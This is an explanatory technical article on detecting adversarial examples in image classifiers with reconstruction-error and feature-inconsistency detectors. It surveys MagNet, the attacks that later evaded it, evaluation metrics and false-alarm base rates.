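# Detecting adversarial examples by reconstruction error and feature inconsistency

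## What adversarial examples are and how a detector decides

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Most research concerns image recognition, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A defender can try to train a model that labels such inputs correctly, or can leave the model alone and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs so that their labels are not used. Some detectors rebuild the input from a compact description and measure how much the copy differs from the original. Others check whether the features inside the network agree with the network's label. Both kinds compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, so a claim to detect 95% of attacks means little unless we know which attacks were tested and how many ordinary inputs the same cut-off flags.

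### A classifier and a small change to its input

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a label. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives each one as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The network's layers use this list to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label.

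Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, though it looked identical to the original.

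Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε moves the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times m, although no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, an optimised attack cut those programs' ranking score by 65% to 87%, while Gaussian noise with the same maximum change per pixel cut it by only 10% to 16%.

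This linear account may be incomplete. In their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also discuss the ideas that adversarial examples lie in regions where natural data are very rare, and that networks learn statistical regularities that predict the label but are not robust. They call the cause an open question. The cause matters for detection because a detector that looks for unnatural inputs relies on adversarial examples being unnatural.

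### Norms and the perturbation budget

"Slightly altered" needs a measure. The usual ones are norms, which condense the list of pixel changes v into a single number:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the formula adds up the absolute changes (the L1 norm). With p = 2, it gives ordinary straight-line distance (L2). As p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest single change (the L-infinity norm). If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by 0.1, the change has an L1 size of 78.4, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. If only one pixel changes, from black (0) to white (1), the size is 1 in all three norms. The one-pixel change is therefore the larger of the two under L-infinity but the smaller under L1 and L2.

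The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows the attacker, measured in a stated norm. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 steps in its range. Tests on MNIST allow far more, often 0.3. The digits are nearly pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can read them without difficulty after changes of about that size. Budgets are therefore comparable only within one dataset and one norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), who used three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledged that no norm matches human perception exactly. A small norm is therefore an imperfect, and sometimes poor, proxy for whether the changed image looks the same to a person.

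### The standard attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Untargeted attacks are easier and need smaller perturbations.

Four attacks appear throughout the literature on detectors. All of them use the gradient of the network's loss, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would grow if that pixel became brighter.

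The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would do little better.

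The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

where ℓ falls as the logit of the target class overtakes the others and c sets how much distance the attacker will pay for that. The elastic-net attack, which *EAD* (2017) introduced, adds β times the L1 norm to the same objective and so favours changes that leave many pixels alone. With β set to zero it becomes the Carlini-Wagner attack again, as *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) points out.

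The choice of attack can decide the result of a test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten published detectors and advised against relying on FGSM, because most defences that detect it fail against stronger attacks. FGSM was designed as a fast demonstration that networks behave almost linearly, not as a subtle attack.

### What the attacker knows

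The least informed attacker, whom Carlini and Wagner call "zero-knowledge," does not know the detector exists and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone. If a detector misses these examples, there is little point in testing it further.

A black-box attacker cannot read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker either works from the model's outputs or trains a substitute model and attacks that instead. Attacking a substitute often works because adversarial examples built for one network tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

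A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design, training procedure and training data, but not its learned parameters. Meng and Chen (2017) introduced this case in *MagNet*, a detector based on reconstruction, because they believed no defence could withstand an attacker who knew more. A white-box attacker also knows the parameters and can compute gradients through both the detector and the classifier.

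A defence-aware attacker uses knowledge of the detector to evade it, optimising a single objective, or alternating between two, so that the classifier errs and the detector's score stays low. Papers do not always distinguish this aim from white-box access. An attacker with full access can still run plain PGD against the classifier and ignore the detector. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) rightly reports such white-box results and its purpose-built attack on the detector in separate tables. A paper that reports only white-box attacks on the classifier has not tested its detector against anyone trying to evade it.

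The meaning of "black-box" varies too. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who observes only outputs. Qin and colleagues let their black-box attacker know the network's architecture. In *MagNet*, every attacker knows the entire classifier, including its parameters, and a black-box attacker is one who does not know the defence's parameters. This attacker is stronger than one who sees only the classifier's outputs.

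### Natural images as a thin surface

Reconstruction detectors assume that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Every 28-by-28 greyscale image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost all of these points look like static. Handwritten digits lie on a thin, curved surface in that space, called a manifold. A step along the manifold makes a 3 a little more slanted or its stroke a little thicker, while a step off it produces something no pen would leave. Meng and Chen reason that adversarial examples lie off the manifold with high probability, because an attacker who adds a computed pattern to the pixels has no reason to move along it.

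An autoencoder gives a way to estimate the distance to the surface. It consists of two networks in sequence: an encoder that turns the image into an internal description, usually a much shorter one, and a decoder that turns the description back into an image. Training on clean images adjusts both to make the copy as close to the original as possible. The autoencoder thus learns to copy the kind of image that it met in training, and it should copy other kinds badly. The distance between an input and its copy,

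$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p$$

is the reconstruction error. An L2 error gives extra weight to a few badly rebuilt pixels, and an L1 error responds more to small faults spread over the whole image.

The existence of this surface is a hypothesis, and not everyone accepts that adversarial examples lie off it. Qin and colleagues cite arguments that adversarial examples can exist within the distribution of natural data, and conclude that a detector that only measures how natural an input looks may not be enough.

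Reconstruction detectors measure the mismatch between an input and a reconstructed copy of it, while feature-inconsistency detectors measure the mismatch between the network's internal behaviour and the label it outputs. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner re-examined compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that carry the predicted label, and flags the input if it has few close neighbours among them. Another switches off random units in the network (dropout) and checks whether the prediction stays stable. A method that *NCCR* (2025) uses as a baseline makes random changes to the network and counts how often the label flips, on the reasoning that an adversarial example sits close to a boundary between classes, so its label should flip more often. The two families overlap. The Deflection detector of Qin, Frosst, Raffel, Cottrell and Hinton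 (2020), for example, combines a reconstruction error with consistency checks.

### From a score to a decision

Whatever a detector measures, it gives each input a score and flags the input as suspicious if the score is above a threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold using only clean images. They score, say, 5,000 such images that were not used in training and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 250 of the images score above it. The detector then flags 5% of clean images like these, and this share is called its false positive rate.

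Qin and colleagues set their threshold this way and did not tune it further. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) still uses the same rule, at a 2% false positive rate, for a detector on models that handle both images and text. The paper's reason is that nobody who deploys a detector knows in advance what the attacks will look like. A threshold fitted to known attacks might work only for those attacks.

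There is no mathematical reason to choose 5%. A lower threshold catches fainter attacks but flags more clean images, so the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns medical scans, leaves the choice to the application, since a clinic may want either few false alarms or as many attacks caught as possible.

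The 5% false positive rate is also an estimate. With 5,000 validation images, the true rate will usually lie within about 0.6 percentage points of it, and with 500 images, within about 1.9. Those margins assume that later clean inputs resemble the validation set, which is a larger source of doubt than the sample size. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested a detector in particle physics, where researchers train detectors on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. The detector flagged some real, unattacked events as adversarial, and the paper concludes that one cannot assume that all real clean data behave like the simulated data. Over repeated training runs, a subset of clean events was also flagged more often than chance would explain. If the same holds for photographs, a detector with a 5% false positive rate overall could still raise false alarms much more often than one time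 in twenty for users with an unusual camera or unusual subjects.

### Measures of success and what each conceals

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, is the least informative measure. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image and catches a fair share of attacks, or worthless if it flags nearly everything.

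The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. It must be read together with the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The true positive rate also does not show how strong the attacks were. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports almost 100% detection for perturbations of limited L2 size, but also reports that its detectors miss some attacks when larger perturbations are allowed.

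AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means random ranking and 0 means a completely reversed ranking. Recent work often uses AUROC as the main measure, including *NCCR* and *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of moving detectors from one network to another.

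AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. A detector that scores 80% of attacks above every clean image, and cannot tell the other 20% from clean ones, has an AUROC of 0.9 and catches about 80% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Another detector might score every attack above 90% of clean images but below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches no attacks even at a 5% false positive rate.

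Qin and colleagues proposed the undetected rate to mend a fault in the true positive rate, which treats every attempted attack as something to catch. Many attempts fail to fool the classifier, and a failed attempt does no harm if it passes. For N targeted attempts, where f is the classifier, tᵢ the chosen label, d the detector's score and θ the threshold, they define

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')=t_i \ \text{and}\ d(x_i')\le\theta\big]$$

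For an untargeted attack, any wrong label takes the place of tᵢ. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 400 wrong labels and the detector flags 300 of those 400. The undetected rate is 10%, because 100 of the 1,000 attempts fool the classifier and escape the detector. Defenders care about this rate, but it falls when the detector improves, when the classifier becomes harder to fool, or when the tester runs a weak attack. It also leaves out false alarms. Reports should therefore give the attack's success rate and the detector's false positive rate alongside it.

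Robust accuracy with detection is the most demanding measure. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses its complement, an error rate, to tie detection to robust classification. An input counts as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every perturbed version within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects:

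$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for all } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon$$

Here y is the true label, d(x, x̂) is the distance between the two images and ⊥ means "rejected". Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. A system that combines a classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images and a detector with a 5% false positive rate can score as low as 87% before any attack, if all the false alarms fall on images that the classifier labelled correctly.

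The measure is defined for all perturbations, but no experiment can try every one. Running attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on the true value, which a better attack may lower. Establishing a lower limit requires a mathematical proof. The measure also doesn't penalize rejecting a perturbed input, so it would record no damage from an attacker who only wants a service to refuse legitimate images.

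### When attacks are rare

Of these measures, only plain accuracy depends on how common attacks are, but in practice the frequency of attacks can matter more than all of them. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are attacks, and runs a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 attacks, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, which makes 49,995 false alarms. About one in 557 of the 50,085 flagged images is an attack.

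| Attacks per million inputs | False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 90,000 | 67% |

A better detection rate barely increases the share of correct flags, which would still be 0.2% if the detector caught all 100 attacks at the 5% setting. To make about half of the flags correct, the operator needs a false positive rate near one in ten thousand, far below the 5%, 2% and 1% at which researchers usually report results. Measuring a rate that small takes a very large set of clean images. Qin and colleagues make the general point that the best threshold depends on the probability that someone attacks the system.

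The harm from 50,000 false alarms depends on what the system does with a flagged image. They may be tolerable if it sends each image to a slower second model, but not if it locks out a customer or stops a vehicle each time.

### Several checks joined by "or"

Designers often run several checks, as *MagNet* does, and flag an input if any of them fires, so that an attacker has to pass them all with a single perturbation. But the false alarms accumulate. If three checks each have a 2% false positive rate and their errors on clean images are independent, a clean image passes all three with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941. The combined detector therefore flags about 5.9% of clean images, nearly three times the rate of any one check. To hold the total at 5%, the designer must lower each check's false positive rate to about 1.7%, and each check then misses attacks that it would have caught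 at 2%.

Independence is only a convenient assumption. If the three checks flag the same clean images, the combined false positive rate stays near 2%, and if they never flag the same image, it reaches 6%. Running all three on clean validation images and counting the images flagged gives the actual rate. The detection rate can't be measured this simply. Three independent checks that each caught half of all attacks would together catch 87.5%, but an attacker who knows about the defence chooses the perturbation to evade all three, so their misses are not independent.

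## Measuring how well an autoencoder rebuilds the input

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017, uses reconstruction error to decide whether to reject an input. It processes inputs before they reach a trained classifier, without changing the classifier. Each input passes through one or more detectors, any of which can reject it. The remaining inputs go to a reformer, an autoencoder that reconstructs them, and the classifier labels the reconstructions. The detectors should catch images far from the manifold of natural images, while the reformer should move images just off the manifold back onto it.

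### Training the autoencoder and setting the threshold

Meng and Chen train their autoencoders only on clean images because they want a defence that does not depend on any particular attack. They point to an earlier detector that was trained on adversarial examples. Training it on slight perturbations made it flag many normal images, while training it on large ones made it miss adversarial examples with slight perturbations.

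For MNIST, the autoencoder is trained on 55,000 images to minimise the mean squared difference between each image and its copy. Another 5,000 images are held back to set thresholds. For CIFAR-10, faint random noise is also added to the training images so that the autoencoder learns to remove noise as well as to copy.

The detector then computes the reconstruction error E(x) for each new input. On MNIST, one autoencoder uses the L1 norm and another uses the L2 norm, to cover both scattered and concentrated errors. Each threshold allows at most 0.1% false positives, or five of the 5,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a single detector uses the L1 norm and allows at most 0.5% false positives.

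### Why small perturbations need a second check

Reconstruction error has a built-in weakness. Suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x, and that the autoencoder removes it perfectly, returning the same copy that it would have made of x. By the triangle inequality,

$$E(x+\delta) = \|x+\delta-\mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p \le E(x) + \|\delta\|_p$$

Even an autoencoder that removes the whole perturbation raises the reconstruction error by at most the perturbation's size. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack needs an average L2 change of only about 0.30. If the autoencoder rebuilds one clean image with a typical error of 0.02 per value and another with 0.03, their L2 errors over 3,072 values are 1.1 and 1.7. The difference between these two clean images is almost twice the increase the attack can cause, so no threshold on the error will reliably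 separate attacks from clean images.

Meng and Chen therefore add a check that looks at the classifier's output instead of the pixels. They run the classifier f on the input and again on the copy, and compare the two sets of class probabilities. A clean image and its copy should get similar probabilities. An adversarial example often depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, so a copy that differs only slightly from it may get quite different ones. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

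$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

which is 0 when the two distributions agree and, with natural logarithms, reaches 0.693 when they have no class in common.

For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck might assign the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to a clean photograph of a cat and (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) to the autoencoder's copy. The average M is (0.89, 0.09, 0.02), and the divergence is 0.0006. An adversarial photograph of a dog also gets (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), but its copy gets (0.30, 0.65, 0.05). M is then (0.60, 0.365, 0.035) and the divergence is 0.21, about 340 times larger, even if the two photographs have the same reconstruction error.

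The check fails when the classifier gives nearly all the probability to the same class for both the image and its copy. Suppose the logits are (30, 10, 0) for an adversarial image and (15, 5, 0) for its copy. The first class's lead is half as large for the copy, but softmax gives that class more than 99.99% in both cases, and the divergence is only about 0.00002. The remedy is to divide every logit by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax. With T = 10, the two vectors become (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) and (0.63, 0.23, 0.14), and the divergence rises to 0.032. Dividing by T also changes the scores of clean images, so each temperature needs its own threshold. Meng and Chen found that low temperatures work better on adversarial examples that the classifier labels with modest confidence, and high temperatures on those it labels with great confidence. On CIFAR-10 they run two such checks, with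 temperatures of 10 and 40, and allow each 1% false positives.

### What MagNet achieved in its own tests

MagNet succeeds on an adversarial example if a detector rejects it or the classifier labels its reformed copy correctly. Meng and Chen report these success rates as "accuracy". The attackers in these tests were black-box in MagNet's sense and built their examples against the classifier alone. DeepFool, one of the attacks, repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack tries to change as few pixels as possible.

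| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet also scored 100% against FGSM on MNIST, but those attacks had budgets of only 0.005 and 0.01, far below the 0.3 common in later tests. The undefended classifier already labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of those images correctly.

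On clean images, the defense lowered accuracy slightly for MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%, and more for CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%. The CIFAR-10 thresholds allow the three detectors together to reject at most 2.5% of the held-back images, so these rejections cannot explain the whole 3.8-point loss. The rest must come from the reformer, whose copies sometimes lose detail that the classifier needs, or from the detectors rejecting a larger share of the test images than of the held-back ones.

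The confidence setting κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack controls how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. Raising κ makes the perturbation larger and more likely to fool other models. Low-confidence examples stay close to the manifold, where the reformer can repair them, while high-confidence examples lie far enough away for the detectors to catch them. Defense accuracy dips between the two, where the reformer has begun to fail but the detectors do not yet catch the examples. Meng and Chen saw this dip on CIFAR-10, though MagNet still stopped more than 80% of attacks at every setting they tried.

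Later researchers found a much deeper drop at intermediate values of κ. In *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, a newly trained MagNet stopped 80% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, 48% at κ = 20 and 97% at κ = 80. The 48% matters most because an attacker can choose κ. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report that they could not reproduce the published results, although they had MagNet's training parameters and Meng's help with the training.

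### Choosing an autoencoder at random

Meng and Chen did not claim to stop an attacker who knows everything. Such an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network and attack that. When Meng and Chen tried this against the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. In response, they borrowed an idea from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each image, so a grey-box attacker can't tell which one will process the input.

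For this to work, the autoencoders must differ from one another. Meng and Chen train n of them together with the loss

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,\mathrm{ae}_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\mathrm{ae}_i(x),\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{ae}_j(x)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards faithful copies, and the second rewards each autoencoder for departing from the average copy. A larger α buys more variety at the price of worse copies.

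The test used eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.2. Accuracy was essentially zero when the attacker had built the examples on the same autoencoder that the defender used, and above 90% when the two differed. When the defender picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is roughly what we would expect, since a random pick misses the attacker's autoencoder seven times in eight, and accuracy of 92.5% on those picks gives 81% overall. Using more autoencoders would bring the result closer to 92.5%, provided that the attacker still prepares for only one of them.

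The test was also easier for the defence than the argument requires. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack targets one network at a time, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and kept only the reformer. They did not test the defence against an attacker who optimises against several autoencoders at once.

### An attacker who trains a private copy

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried exactly that. Playing the attacker, they trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and searched for one perturbation that would beat all 32. With reformers R_j, detector scores D_j and thresholds τ_j, they minimised

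$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as the classifier gives each reformed copy the attacker's chosen label. The third term is zero for every detector whose score is already below its threshold, so only detectors that would still flag the input affect the search. The weights c and d balance the three terms. Carlini and Wagner also made their detectors stricter than the defender's, with false positive rates of 1% instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between the two collections.

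The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, with randomly chosen target classes and without using the defender's parameters. MagNet did increase the average L2 change the attack needed, from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.45 shifts each pixel value by about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is still very faint.

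A perturbation that worked against 32 of these autoencoders usually worked against a thirty-third, because they had all learned to copy the same images. Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret therefore protects less than a cipher's secret key, where a message prepared for one key is useless with another. One limitation is that the published code covered only MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its description.

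### An attacker who has never heard of MagNet

The elastic-net attack often evaded MagNet without even this much preparation. Lu and colleagues built examples against the classifier alone and then passed them to MagNet, the situation in which MagNet had done best. At its most effective settings, the attack got about 90% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the plain Carlini-Wagner attack.

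The difference comes from the L1 penalty. After each step, the elastic-net attack resets every pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and moves the rest back toward their original values by β. This leaves fewer but larger changes. On CIFAR-10, with β at 0.1, its successful examples had an average L1 size of 3.2 and an L2 size of 0.68, compared with 3.7 and 0.13 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lu and colleagues argue that dropping changes to unimportant pixels makes the examples transfer better from the undefended classifier to the defended one.

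Lu and colleagues trained new autoencoders for MagNet with an L1 loss instead of squared error, but the elastic-net attack still succeeded. This suggests that the choice of squared error, which might have made the original autoencoders less sensitive to L1 differences, does not alone explain MagNet's failure.

*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* adds a check to MagNet that measures how much information the classifier's output for the input shares with its output for the autoencoder's copy. It estimates this with a generator that produces images of a requested class. On MNIST at κ = 15, the share of elastic-net attacks that MagNet stopped rose from 16% to 47%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was at most four percentage points. The generator produced convincing digits but poor CIFAR-10 images, and the paper suggests that the check may be only as good as its generator.

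### How much the autoencoder should be able to copy

An autoencoder is useful for detection only if it reconstructs clean images well and perturbations badly. Designers usually try to achieve this with a bottleneck, an internal representation too small to hold every detail. If the bottleneck is too small, reconstructions of clean images are blurred, and their errors become large and varied enough to hide the effect of small perturbations. If it is too large, the autoencoder reproduces the perturbation along with the image. In the extreme case, ae(x + δ) = ae(x) + δ, so the perturbation doesn't change the reconstruction error.

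None of the three layers in MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder reduces the width or height of the image, so it has no bottleneck in this sense. It is limited instead by its small number of filters, the pattern detectors that each layer slides across the image. The first two layers have three filters each. Lu and colleagues raised this to 256 and measured the best success rate the elastic-net attack could reach.

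| MagNet version | Elastic-net success, MNIST | Elastic-net success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| 256 filters | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Default plus two divergence checks | 55.6% | already in the default |
| 256 filters plus two divergence checks | 66.3% | not applicable |

The larger autoencoders reconstructed clean images better and protected better against the plain Carlini-Wagner attack, but they let more elastic-net examples through. On CIFAR-10 with a weak L1 penalty (β = 0.001), however, the larger autoencoder stopped more attacks than the small one. No single capacity is therefore best, and tuning it against one attack may weaken the detector against another. On MNIST, the divergence checks helped far more than a larger autoencoder did, but more than half the attacks still succeeded.

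A network that rebuilds its input can also make a perturbation worse. APE-GAN, another defence that Carlini and Wagner examined, trains a generator to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. Their attack succeeded every time, and the generator's outputs were further from the originals than the adversarial images were, at an average distance of 5.8 compared with 4.3. The attack made the generator strengthen faint lines that it was supposed to erase.

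### Comparing what images show

Pixel distance does not distinguish a change of texture from a change of subject. Suppose a classifier labels a slightly perturbed photograph of a cat as "dog". A faithful copy still shows the cat, so the pixel error is tiny even though the label is wrong. ContraNet, a detector that *MixDefense* (2021) presents as one layer of a larger defence, generates the copy from both the input and the predicted label. In place of pixel distance, it uses a second network, trained to judge similarity, to compare the copy with the input. If the label is "dog", the copy should take on features of a dog, and the second network should rate the two images as dissimilar.

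This design is attractive because small perturbations no longer help the attacker. A smaller perturbation reduces the reconstruction error measured in pixels, but not the contradiction between a picture of a cat and the label "dog". *MixDefense* argues that this contradiction becomes clearer as the perturbation shrinks, because the image still unmistakably shows a cat.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Reconstruction-based Semantic Inconsistency* (2024) reports that ContraNet's reliance on the classifier's predicted label makes it worse at recognising clean images as clean. One likely cause is that the classifier sometimes mislabels a clean image, and the copy then contradicts the input just as it would in an attack. The 2024 detector does not use the label and instead checks for contradictions between the classifier's features for the input and for its copy. This makes it more like MagNet's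 divergence check, which also uses the classifier to compare the two, but compares final probabilities instead of features. Both designs use a neural network to measure similarity, so an attacker with access to that network may be able to fool it as well.

### Variational autoencoders and frequencies

A variational autoencoder (VAE) regulates its internal description in a different way. Its encoder turns each image into a small cloud of possible descriptions, and training adds a penalty for clouds that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution:

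$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here z is the description, q(z|x) is the distribution over descriptions that the encoder produces for x, p(x|z) is the decoder, p(z) is the standard distribution, and D_KL measures how much q(z|x) differs from p(z). The weight β is unrelated to the β of the elastic-net attack. The penalty is meant to pull an adversarial example's description towards those of normal images, so that the copy loses the perturbation and the reconstruction error rises.

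Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, apply VAEs to frequencies as well as pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). One VAE rebuilds the amplitudes and another the phases. To test the amplitudes, the method combines the rebuilt ones with the original phases, turns the result back into an image, and compares that image with the input using a network's internal activations. The researchers chose frequencies because they found that adversarial changes there affected the classifier's logits over more of the image than changes in the pixels did.

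On CIFAR-10, the amplitude version with an independent pre-trained network for the comparison reached an AUROC of 0.93 for attacks built on the protected classifier and 0.92 for attacks built on a different, ordinarily trained network. AUROC fell to 0.73 when the attacker's network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained to resist perturbations, and to 0.65 when the attacker used an ensemble of two such networks. Over the five settings, the amplitude version averaged 0.83 and the corresponding pixel version 0.80, so using frequencies improved detection, but attacks built on adversarially trained networks remained harder to detect.

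Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence on the protected classifier, but their own design keeps some of that dependence. Their final detector learns from adversarial examples generated using that classifier, so it lacks the independence from particular attacks that MagNet was designed to have.

### Diffusion models as rebuilders

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) uses one without an encoder. The model G turns a random noise pattern z into an image, and the method measures the mean squared difference between that image and the suspicious input. A gradient step then adjusts z to reduce the difference. After a few rounds of this, G(z) serves as the copy. Since the model has learned only from clean images, it should reproduce the clean content of the input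 before it reproduces the perturbation.

After the same number of rounds, clean images had markedly smaller reconstruction errors than attacked ones, so Silva and colleagues propose using the error to detect attacks. Reconstruction also made the classifier more accurate on attacked images. On MNIST, its accuracy rose from 6% to 96% on PGD examples and from 1% to 88% on examples from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Accuracy on clean digits was 99.1% both before and after reconstruction, to one decimal place. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy on PGD examples rose from 27% to 85%.

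These figures are for an attacker who knows the classifier, which is how the paper defines white-box access. They don't cover an attacker who also calculates the effect of the diffusion model. The number of rounds acts as a bottleneck. With too few rounds, the copy misses parts of a clean image, but with enough, the search could in principle begin to fit the perturbation too. Each copy took 0.28 seconds on the graphics card used in the paper, even for small greyscale images.

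### An intrusion detector in July 2026

Reconstruction error is also commonly used to detect attacks on computer networks. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal traffic, and the system raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs new traffic poorly. An attacker can evade such a system by adjusting malicious traffic until the autoencoder reconstructs it well. PANDA, a 2024 framework for such attacks, converts 235 packets into a black-and-white image with one row for each packet and one column for each bit. It then applies a single FGSM step to the first 32 columns, which record the time between packets, and leaves all other fields, including addresses, unchanged.

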